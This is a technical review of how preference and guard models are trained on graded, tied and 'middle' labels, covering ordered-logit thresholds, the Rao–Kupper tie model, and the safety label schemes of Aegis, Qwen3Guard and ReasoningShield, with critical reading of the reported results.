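Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these methods require someone to pick the numbers, and to pick them again whenever the levels change. None of the methods is based on an account of how annotators choose a level. Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose the ordered-logit model, a standard statistical tool for ordered categories.

Let $s$ be A's score minus B's. Suppose an annotator perceives this gap with some random error $\varepsilon$. Thresholds divide the number line into intervals, one for each label, and the annotator picks the label whose interval contains the perceived gap $s + \varepsilon$. With three strengths of preference on each side and a level for no preference in between, there are seven intervals and six thresholds.

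The perceived gap falls below a threshold $\zeta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\zeta - s$. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, the probability of this is

$$P(s + \varepsilon \le \zeta) = \sigma(\zeta - s)$$

The probability of a label whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$ is the probability of falling below $b$ minus the probability of falling below $a$:

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

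The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the label the annotator chose. With a single threshold at zero, there are only two labels, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side, and at −0.5, −1.5 and −3 on B's. (These are invented values.) For a gap of 1, the model predicts:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| B much better | 1.8% |
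| B better | 5.8% |
| B slightly better | 10.7% |
| No preference | 19.5% |
| A slightly better | 24.5% |
| A better | 25.8% |
| A much better | 11.9% |

For the two pairs at the start, the loss is 1.41 if the annotator chose "slightly better" and 2.13 if the annotator chose "much better". The second figure matches the margin loss exactly because the top interval has no upper end. Its probability is therefore $\sigma(s - 3)$, and the loss is a margin loss whose margin is the highest threshold.

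The two methods differ at the lower levels. A "slightly better" label sets a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1.5 on the gap, and training pulls the gap towards their midpoint. The push is $\sigma(a-s) + \sigma(b-s) - 1$, where $a$ is the floor, $b$ is the ceiling and $s$ is the gap. It is 0.44 at a gap of 0, zero at a gap of 1 and −0.44 at a gap of 2. A slight preference therefore counts as evidence against a large gap, which it can't do under the plain, margin or scaled losses.

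Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to choose them. If annotators use "much better" freely, the top threshold comes down.

The model assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Two annotation companies labelled its 40,476 pairs on the same scale as before. One company labelled the general, science and coding subsets, where the most common labels were close to "better" on either side. The other labelled the multilingual subset, where labels clustered around no preference.

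They suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses really were closer in quality. If the training was responsible, "slightly better" from one company may describe the same gap as "better" from the other, and neither a fixed margin nor a shared threshold can be right for both. Separate thresholds for each company would be easy to add.

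### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Learned thresholds create a new problem, because the model can lower its loss without learning anything new about the responses, by multiplying every score and threshold by the same number. In the example above, a score gap of 1, with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, gives "slightly better" a probability of 24%. Doubling all three numbers raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%.

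Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, the loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this because their loss grows with the multiplier. The risk of unbounded growth remains even though real data contain many contradictory labels, because a large model trained for several passes can memorize most of its data. In their experiments without a penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

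The solution is to add a penalty to the loss, $\lambda \lVert \zeta \rVert^2$, which is the sum of the squared thresholds times a constant. The penalty applies only to the thresholds, but it also limits the scale of the scores, because the gaps between scores have to land between the thresholds. The best value of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and the dataset. The method therefore still needs some manual tuning, though one number for overall scale is easier to justify than a separate margin for each level.

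### What symmetry assumes

In the symmetric version of the model, each threshold on B's side is the negative of the matching threshold on A's side, which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. This assumes that swapping the two responses on the screen would only reverse the label, for example from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better".

A bias can break this symmetry only if it depends on which response comes first. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that biases such as loss aversion could break it, if people are readier to criticize one response strongly than to endorse the other. But strong criticism of B and strong endorsement of A produce the same label, "A is much better than B".

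HelpSteer2-Preference may show a small effect of this kind, since the second response won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Only the first explanation calls for asymmetric thresholds, because if the second responses were better, they should get higher scores instead.

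### Results on six combinations of model and data

Afsharrad and colleagues trained preference models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on HelpSteer3. (Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral, so two of the three are close relatives.) These are the average RewardBench scores, in per cent, with the symmetric version of the ordered-logit model in the last column:

| Starting model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
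|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the six | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

The ordered-logit model beat all three alternatives in three of the six rows, and in one of those it led by 0.2 points. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, it tied for last. Its mean is still the highest, 1.7 points above the scaled loss's.

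The researchers also used RM-Bench, which was designed to be harder than RewardBench. Wang and colleagues argue in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that RewardBench is no longer useful for the best preference models, which score above 95%, and that the format of some of its maths answers reveals which are right. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the right and wrong answers come from the same model and may differ by a single word. In its hardest comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one.

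On this benchmark, the ordered-logit model beat the alternatives in four of the six settings. Its mean was 63.8%, compared with 62.8% for the margin loss and 62.0% for the scaled loss. On RewardBench, the scaled loss did better than the margin loss, so the results don't show which of these older methods is better.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the runs seem to vary a good deal. On HelpSteer2, soft labels were the worst of the four methods with Mistral (69.4%) and the best with Zephyr (80.7%). The two models are so similar that it is hard to see why the loss would suit only one of them. An average lead of one or two points is encouraging under these conditions, but it doesn't justify calling the advantage consistent, as the paper does.

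The symmetric version did better than the asymmetric one in five of the six RewardBench settings. This is consistent with annotators mostly treating the two positions alike, but the symmetric version also has three fewer thresholds to estimate, which leaves fewer chances for error.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested another way of learning thresholds, the all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. It did worse than the symmetric ordered-logit model in most settings. (Anyone who wants to reuse it should check the indices. As printed, the formula gives "no preference" and "slightly better" the same interval, but "slightly worse" its own.)

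### Errors and exact levels

The comparison with the plain loss looks more impressive. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the plain loss led to 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordered-logit model led to 282, a reduction of 35%. In those errors, the wrong response scored above the right one by an average of 3.83 with the plain loss and 0.50 with the ordered-logit model.

The number of errors is a fair comparison, although it covers only one of the six settings and leaves out the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Comparing the size of the errors is unfair because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the ordered-logit scores within a narrow range, while nothing in the plain loss limits how far scores can spread. Dividing every score from the plain model by eight would reduce its average error to about 0.48, but it would still get the same 433 pairs wrong. A fair measure would compare the size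 of each model's errors with its own typical gap between scores.

Because the ordered-logit model predicts a label, researchers can also check how often that label is right. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the model predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On HelpSteer2's test set of 448 pairs, those figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Its exact accuracy on HelpSteer2's training data was 60.2%, so much of what it learned about levels did not carry over to new pairs.

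Whether 29.7% is good depends on how well a simple guess would do. In the full HelpSteer2-Preference data, about 22% of pairs have a final label of zero and another 33% are one level from zero. If the test set has the same mix, always guessing "no preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordered-logit model clearly beats that guess, but not by much on exact levels.

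Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with preference models trained on the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, with thresholds added after training. The best of these were exactly right 16.1% of the time and within one level 48.7%. They conclude that a model has to learn the scores and thresholds together. But these results are worse than the constant guess, which suggests that the added thresholds fitted the training pairs and failed on new ones. Thresholds fitted on held-out pairs would have been a stronger baseline.

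### Moving every label by one level

To test how much the exact grades matter, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved some of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down one level, without going past the ends of the scale, and retrained the Llama model. In a separate test, they replaced labels with completely random ones.

| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, replaced at random |
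|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The model scored as well as it had with the original labels when every label was off by one level, except for some at the ends of the scale that could not be shifted further. On RM-Bench, it lost less than a point.

One reason is that moving a label by one level never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes "better" or "no preference", and "much better" becomes "better" or stays the same. Replacing half the labels at random, however, reverses about one preference in five, and the score falls by almost 9 points. Which response a label favors evidently matters far more than the exact strength of the preference.

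Another reason is that the errors cancel. A label is as likely to move up as down, so the average strength across thousands of similar pairs stays about the same. The paper calls this "systematic shift noise" and compares it to annotators who consistently overrate or underrate their preferences, but the shifts are closer to random than consistent. If all annotators consistently overrated their preferences, the learned thresholds could move to compensate. The experiment doesn't test the case where only some annotators do this and one set of thresholds has to fit both groups.

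RewardBench also tests only the order of the scores, so a preference model's score gaps could stop reflecting how much better one response is than another without lowering its result. A developer who needs only a correct ranking can probably tolerate imprecise grades, but it would be risky to assume the same for one who needs the gaps to reflect the size of an improvement, for example to give a small improvement a small reward.

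The experiment also doesn't show whether the grades helped. One way to test this would be to train the same ordered-logit model on labels reduced to "A better", "no preference" and "B better". If it did just as well, the benefit would come from the thresholds or the penalty, not from the grades.

The table also helps judge the earlier comparisons. Moving 75% of the labels lowered the score by 3.5 points, while moving all of them raised it by 0.3. Moving more labels can't really have helped, so single runs must differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the labels. This variation is larger than most of the average differences between the losses.

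### When finer grades beat binary ones

Liu and colleagues approach graded comparisons from the other end. They ask what graded labels would have to mean for the soft-label loss to be correct. Let $Z$ be the number attached to a label, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". Their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is the average label from annotators drawn at random from a population. The right-hand side is the share of that whole population that would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. A single annotator may be far off as long as the average is right. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

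Binary labels always meet the condition, because the average of the 1s and 0s is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. With graded labels, the average can differ from that share. For example, if everyone rates $y_1$ "slightly better", 100% prefer it but the average label is 0.75.

To avoid this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That makes the numbers consistent, but annotators then estimate how many people would agree with them instead of how much better the response is. Under this definition, a tiny improvement that nobody disputes should get the strongest label.

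If the condition holds, graded labels are at least as good as binary ones. A graded label of 0.75, for example, can be turned into a binary label by tossing a coin that comes up heads 75% of the time and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This gives a valid binary label with the same average. The toss adds noise but no information, so a model trained on the graded label can't do worse in expectation than one trained on the binary label.

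The theorem uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. Liu and colleagues prove that this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones, and is lowest when each label is the true population share.

The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit, and with unlimited data there would be none, because every label scheme that meets the condition leads to the same expected loss. It also doesn't show that five levels are always better than three. Annotators with five levels might use only the two extremes, which would make their labels no better than binary ones. The benefit depends on whether someone could produce the coarser labels by adding noise to the finer ones.

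In their experiments with simulated labels, most of the gain came from the first extra level. These are the RewardBench scores of the two small preference models they trained:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact population share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three to five added 0.8 points for one and almost nothing for the other. On data similar to the training data, the differences were at most about half a point, no larger than the variation between runs.

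Developers have not always used all the grades they collected. Liu and colleagues point out that Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The theorem gives a reason to keep all four levels, provided that the numbers assigned to them are about right. If they aren't, a model trained with the soft-label loss learns the wrong probabilities, and neither more data nor more annotators will fix this. Learned thresholds avoid this particular risk because nobody assigns the numbers in advance.

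### Putting the levels in the output

A preference model can also have several rating levels, even when it is trained on binary comparisons. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives every response a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It uses the probabilities that the underlying language model already assigns to the digits as its next word, so it needs no extra layer.

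Training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{i=2}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j)$$

Suppose the chosen response gets a 7 or a 5 with equal probability, and the rejected one gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability. A 7 beats both of the rejected response's possible ratings and a 5 beats only the 4, so the probability that the chosen response wins is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Equal ratings don't count as a win.

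The scores now stay between 1 and 9, but comparisons alone don't give them a fixed meaning. The loss for any single pair is lowest when the chosen response scores 9 and the rejected one scores 1, even if both are mediocre. The researchers therefore also label each response bad, normal or good, corresponding to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one normal, training rewards the model for putting its probability on 7–9 for the chosen response and 4–6 for the rejected one.

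In the simplest version, every rating within the correct region counts equally, so training does not favor a 9 over a 7. The paper's method, region flooding tuning, enlarges the rewarded area so that training still rewards moving the two ratings further apart. Removing this feature lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of verifiable answers.

In the clearest test of the new loss, training the same 32-billion-parameter language model with Bradley–Terry instead lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper's larger figures, such as a lead of 2.9 points over the best earlier result, come from comparisons with other developers' models, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

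A test on role-playing conversations includes the margin loss. It has 500 questions with five to ten responses each, and the overall score combines the accuracy on pairs with how often the model's top and bottom choices deserve their places:

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ratings from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
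| Ratings from 1 to 9, with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The probabilities over nine ratings perform almost no better than a simple margin here, while the quality labels bring 1.1 and 2.1 points more. But on four general benchmarks, adding the quality labels to the 32-billion-parameter model lowered the average from 74.2 to 73.9, though the score on verifiable answers rose. The researchers attribute the drop to the labels on the general data, which an AI grader produced and people lightly corrected. The role-play labels received more careful human work.

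Quality labels have a clearer effect on what a score means. Experts picked 100 good responses and 100 bad ones. The model trained on comparisons alone generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below it. With quality labels, the good responses scored 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3. A developer could reasonably reject every response that such a model scores below 4, which would make no sense with Bradley–Terry scores.

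Nine levels are still too coarse to rank responses if each score must be a single level. When the researchers used the most probable rating as the score instead of the probability-weighted average of all nine, results fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mostly because so many responses tied. The average can be 6.8 for one response and 7.1 for another even when the most probable rating for both is 7.

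## What a middle label means

Annotators choose a middle label, such as "neutral", "tie", "borderline", "controversial" or "needs caution", for at least four reasons. The response may be middling, or two responses may be equally good. The annotator may not know the answer, or may know that one company's policy would allow the response and another's would forbid it. A developer who needs numbers may well turn all of these labels into 0.5.

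Suppose a scheme scores bad responses 0 and good ones 1, and a teenager asks how much of two painkillers it is safe to take together. Each of these cases could end up as 0.5:

| What happened | What the label records | Target that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The doses are right, but the response leaves out the daily maximum | Middling quality | 0.5 |
| Two responses are both complete and correct, so the annotator marks a tie | Equality | The same score for both, here 1 |
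| The annotator has no medical training and can't check the dose | Doubt | 0 or 1, once somebody has checked |
| The doses are right, but a school's policy forbids medical advice to minors and a pharmacy's allows it | A difference between policies | 0 for the school, 1 for the pharmacy |

A preference model that learns 0.5 from every row scores only the first row correctly. It gives a complete answer the same reward as an incomplete one because the complete answer was tied with another. It also gives 0.5 to a dangerous dose that the annotator couldn't check. A later cut-off can't fix this, because a threshold of 0.6 would block the two correct answers and a threshold of 0.4 would let the dangerous dose through.

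A pharmacist could settle the third case, but no number of pharmacists could settle the fourth, because nobody disagrees about the facts. (The "Not Sure" option in *FalseReject* keeps doubt off the scale altogether, which seems the right place for it.)

### The Bradley–Terry model with ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for a tie, since the two responses' chances of winning add up to 100%. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a parameter $\theta$, which is at least 1:

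$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + \theta\, e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \log\theta)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(i \succ j) - P(j \succ i)$$

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived gap is below a threshold, $\log\theta$. This is the ordered-logit model with three labels and thresholds at $\log\theta$ and $-\log\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

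Two responses with scores of 2 and 1 have strengths of 7.39 and 2.72. When $\theta$ is 2, the first wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2 × 2.72), or 57.6%. The second wins with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 2 × 7.39), or 15.5%. The remaining 26.9% is the chance of a tie. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is a third when $\theta$ is 2 and two-thirds when it is 5.

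If the annotator marks a tie in this example, training narrows the gap with a push of −0.42. If the annotator must pick a winner and tosses a coin, the plain loss gives a push of 0.27 half the time and −0.73 the other half. The average is −0.23, so coin tosses also narrow the gap in the long run, but half of them wrongly widen it.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated how forcing annotators to pick a winner changes the scores, assuming that annotators who see no difference choose at random. In the example, the first response then wins 57.6% of the time outright and another 13.4% by chance. Fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model to this 71% win rate gives a gap of 0.90 instead of 1. The order of the responses never changes, but the gaps shrink more as $\theta$ grows, and small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. When $\theta$ is 5, a gap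 of 1 becomes 0.58 and a gap of 5 becomes 4.06.

### What happened when researchers modelled ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tried to undo the shrinkage without any tie labels, by correcting the gaps in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for an assumed $\theta$. A tiny language model trained with direct preference optimization ranked 53.3% of held-out pairs correctly without the correction and 60.4% with $\theta$ at 5. They then trained a larger model with the same $\theta$, and two AI judges preferred its responses to an uncorrected model's in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. These gains are modest, and the uncorrected tiny model was barely better than chance.

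The researchers needed ties for their main experiment, but the Anthropic data has none, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers built training sets with different shares of them. They then compared ordinary direct preference optimization, which treats one response in every pair as the winner, with a version that models ties.

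The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when the training set contained only ties. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, it came out ahead whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. Its results were slightly weaker with the roles reversed. This is evidence that forcing a winner does harm, but the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, discarding the ties. A model trained only on ties learns mainly to keep the relative probabilities of the responses unchanged, and that may be enough to beat a model trained on arbitrary winners.

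Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, did include that alternative. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. They did something similar for summaries. Ordinary direct preference optimization did worse when trained on both kinds of pair than on clear pairs alone. Two tie-aware versions of the method, one using Rao and Kupper's formula, could train on the tied pairs without this loss.

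For task performance, the main benefit of modelling ties was avoiding the harm of forced winners, which discarding the ties also avoids. Including the ties did keep the trained model closer to its starting point, which may help when a preference model's scores are unreliable far from the data. Neither study used ties that people had marked.

### Whether to offer annotators a tie

The argument for forbidding ties is that annotators paid per label can skim both responses and press a tie button, but must look for a difference if they have to choose. Wang and colleagues left the tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason, but they didn't also have annotators label the same pairs with a tie button, so their data can't show whether the rule made people look harder.

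The argument against forcing a choice is that people will invent preferences. Liu, Ge and Zhu give an example from Anthropic's data in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. A crowdworker had to call one of them better. Ten preference models trained on the data scored the two responses only 0.003 apart on average.

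Another of their examples is less convincing. For a question about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one response lists several themes and the other rambles about homelessness and raising children. Many readers would prefer the list. The ten models' average gap is zero here too, but the standard deviation is 0.36, so individual models did prefer one or the other. Such preferences can average to zero without the two responses being tied.

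Invented preferences do the most harm when each pair has only one label, because they can't be told apart from real ones. Extra annotators help, though three people choosing at random will still all agree a quarter of the time. If they instead fall back on length or on whichever response they read last, their invented preferences will agree, and adding annotators will only make the pattern look more reliable. Forbidding ties seems reasonable with several annotators per pair and a separate level for very slight preferences, but with one annotator per pair I would allow them.

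AI graders differ widely in how readily they call a tie. In the corpus behind *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people comparing two arguments chose a tie in 14% to 18% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging. One small language model chose it in up to 92% of cases, while larger models chose it less often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn cases a tie, even though the label also covered pairs in which both responses were poor. The value of $\theta$ therefore depends on the grader as much as on the responses, and a developer who mixes graders should fit a separate value for each.

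A tie may also be weak evidence that two models are equally good. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, 30% to 40% of votes are ties, and the usual rating systems respond to a tie by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ignoring ties when updating the ratings made them 0.5% to 3% better at predicting later votes, including later ties, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes brought no improvement.

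Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings had little effect. So a tie between two answers doesn't show that the models that wrote them are equally good. This isn't a reason to remove ties from a preference model's training data, because two correct answers to an easy sum deserve equal scores.

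### "Needs caution" in Aegis

Middle labels for safety usually apply to a single prompt or response, so they don't usually mean that two responses are equal, but the other three meanings are easy to confuse. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset for training guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The dataset includes the label "needs caution" so that ambiguous content doesn't automatically count as unsafe. A developer can treat content with this label as safe to get a permissive guard model, or as unsafe to get a defensive one.

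Annotators were to use the middle label when they weren't sure whether a text was toxic, or when they had too little context to tell. For example, an exclamation accusing somebody of wanting to hurt the speaker could come from a frightened person or from a play. However, the instructions for the guard model also describe the category as text that is toxic or goes against social norms, which sounds more like mild harm than doubt. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which describes a successor dataset, gives the label a third purpose, which is to allow for differences between products. Users of a gaming assistant may tolerate dark humour that users of a business product wouldn't.

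The middle label therefore covers doubt, mild harm and differences between policies. A gaming company that treats the label as safe allows the jokes it wants, but also possible threats that an annotator couldn't judge without more context. The label accounts for about 13% of the original dataset's labels, more than any single category of harm.

How somebody counts it changes the test set as well as the model. The original test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "needs caution":

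| Treatment of "needs caution" | Items in the test set | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 1,199 | 53% |
| Counted as unsafe | 1,199 | 66% |
| Left out | 1,051 | 61% |

Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, one for each way of counting. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that really are unsafe (precision) with the share of unsafe items that the model flags (recall). On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the permissive version scored 77 out of 100 and the defensive version 68. On Aegis's own test set, the defensive version scored higher, 85 to 76.

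Some of that reversal follows from the scoring rule. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports that the Aegis evaluation always counts "needs caution" as unsafe, as the defensive version had learned to do. Zheng and colleagues removed items with that label from their own training and test data. Their small classifier scored 89, but they compared this with scores on a test set that still included them.

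The two versions of Llama Guard were about equally good at ranking texts by risk. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance at every possible threshold, was 84.7 and 84.4 on OpenAI's data and 94.1 for both on Aegis. Counting the middle label differently mostly moved the point at which the model labels a text unsafe, and a developer might have achieved much the same by adjusting the threshold of a single model.

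### "Controversial" in Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, defines the middle label more specifically. "Controversial" content is harmful in some contexts but not others, or may be treated as harmful by some applications but not others. The team had few examples of it, so they used disagreement between classifiers to find more.

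The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a classifier more tolerant, so that it called some borderline texts safe. They therefore split their data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose classifier on the first half by varying the mix of examples. Both classifiers then labelled the second half. If they agreed on a text, it kept that label, and if they disagreed, it was labelled controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. (In the report, the strict classifier received the extra safe examples. That contradicts the finding about tolerance, so the two descriptions are probably switched.) Finally, the team used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

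This method finds texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which aren't always the texts on which policies differ. A text can be near the boundary because it is confusing or because similar training examples have wrong labels. Two companies can also disagree about a text that is far from the boundary. If one company bans all gambling advice and another allows it, both classifiers may still confidently call a poker tip safe, so the tip will never be labeled controversial. The two classifiers differ in overall strictness, while real policies also differ by subject.

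The team tested the label by training a 4-billion-parameter guard model with and without it. These are the F1 scores on four of the seven sets of English prompts, with averages that I calculated for all seven:

| Test set | Binary labels | Controversial counted as safe | Controversial counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 80.9 | 66.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 80.2 | 67.9 |
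| Aegis | 86.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Average of all seven | 85.8 | 85.1 | 85.6 |

On OpenAI's data, counting controversial prompts as safe raised the score by 10 points over binary labels, and counting them as unsafe lowered it by about 2. On Aegis, counting them as unsafe worked better. The team attributes this to Aegis's stricter policy. But if their evaluation also counted "needs caution" as unsafe, part of the advantage comes from how Nvidia's researchers scored their own middle label. The gap between the two ways of counting is much smaller on Aegis 2.0, whose creators counted "needs caution" as safe in their experiments.

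Neither mode beats binary labels on average. The gain appears only when someone picks the better mode for each test set, which raises the average to 89.4. The report calculates its headline averages this way, as a note under the results explains. The largest model averages 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of the best competitor, PolyGuard, at 87.0. In either mode alone it would average about 86, slightly behind PolyGuard. Its lead on English responses is more secure, because it averages 83.6 even when controversial responses always count as unsafe, against 79.9 for the best competitor.

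Choosing a mode is still a sensible way to use such a model. A developer knows whether the product is a children's tutor or a crime-writing tool and can choose before seeing any results. But the competitors had no such choice in the comparison, and the team didn't test whether moving a binary classifier's threshold would have brought the same gain. (A developer must also decide what the label means as a reward. In one of the team's reinforcement learning experiments, a controversial response earned zero, just like an unsafe one.)

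*FlexGuard* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that moving the threshold is enough. Existing guard models did substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with thresholds tuned for each setting. FlexGuard replaces the middle label with a risk score from 0 to 100 and lets each developer choose the cut-off. This allows finer adjustments than three labels do, but it still assumes that stricter and looser policies rank texts in the same order.

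### "Potentially harmful" in ReasoningShield

A middle label is easier to interpret when it records severity alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, built a guard model for reasoning traces, the working that some language models write out before they answer. A trace can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. The scheme has three levels:

| Level | Definition, in short |
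|---|---|
| Safe (0) | Deals with a harmless request, rejects a harmful one or is irrelevant, with no risk of misuse |
| Potentially harmful (0.5) | Responds to a harmful request with partial or conceptual information, but without the details needed to carry it out |
| Harmful (1) | Gives specific instructions or other details that directly help somebody do harm |

A trace that mentions that building a bomb requires explosive materials belongs in the middle, and one that gives the steps belongs at the top. An annotator can check this by looking for usable details, without guessing what some company's policy might be. (As on any ordinal scale, the 0.5 is only a name for the level.)

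Li, Wang and colleagues also avoided using the middle label for disagreement between annotators. Three researchers labelled each trace for the test set, and at least two had to choose the same level for the trace to be included. If the labels had been averaged instead, a trace that one annotator called "safe" and another called "harmful" would have scored 0.5, the same as a trace that both found potentially harmful.

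The 3-billion-parameter version of their guard model had an F1 of 93.0 for safe traces, 82.4 for potentially harmful ones and 91.9 for harmful ones. Some drop in the middle is expected, because the middle label can be confused with two adjacent labels and the others with only one. Traces that the model wrongly labelled safe often involved misinformation that it needed outside knowledge to recognize, while those it wrongly labelled harmful often discussed cybersecurity in an educational setting.

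Larger models classified the middle level, "potentially harmful", more accurately. When the researchers trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same data, accuracy on these traces rose from 65.4% with 0.5 billion parameters to 83.7% with 32 billion. This suggests that the label reflects something in the text that larger models can detect more reliably, and isn't just a catch-all for traces that don't fit the other levels.

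Developers can also count "potentially harmful" as either safe or unsafe, but they have a clearer idea of what they are letting through. On BeaverTails, a dataset of ordinary answers, counting it as safe raised the guard model's precision from 82% to 91% but lowered the share of unsafe answers it caught from 84% to 66%.

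## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness grades into one reward

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.2 and 0.9. Neither is better until somebody decides how much each grade counts. Reinforcement learning forces that decision, because it makes some responses more probable at the expense of others. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training pushes the odds between two responses towards

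$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting probability of a response, $r$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula has room for only one reward per response. Even Safe RLHF, which scores harm with a separate cost model, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score during training.

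### Three rules applied to three responses

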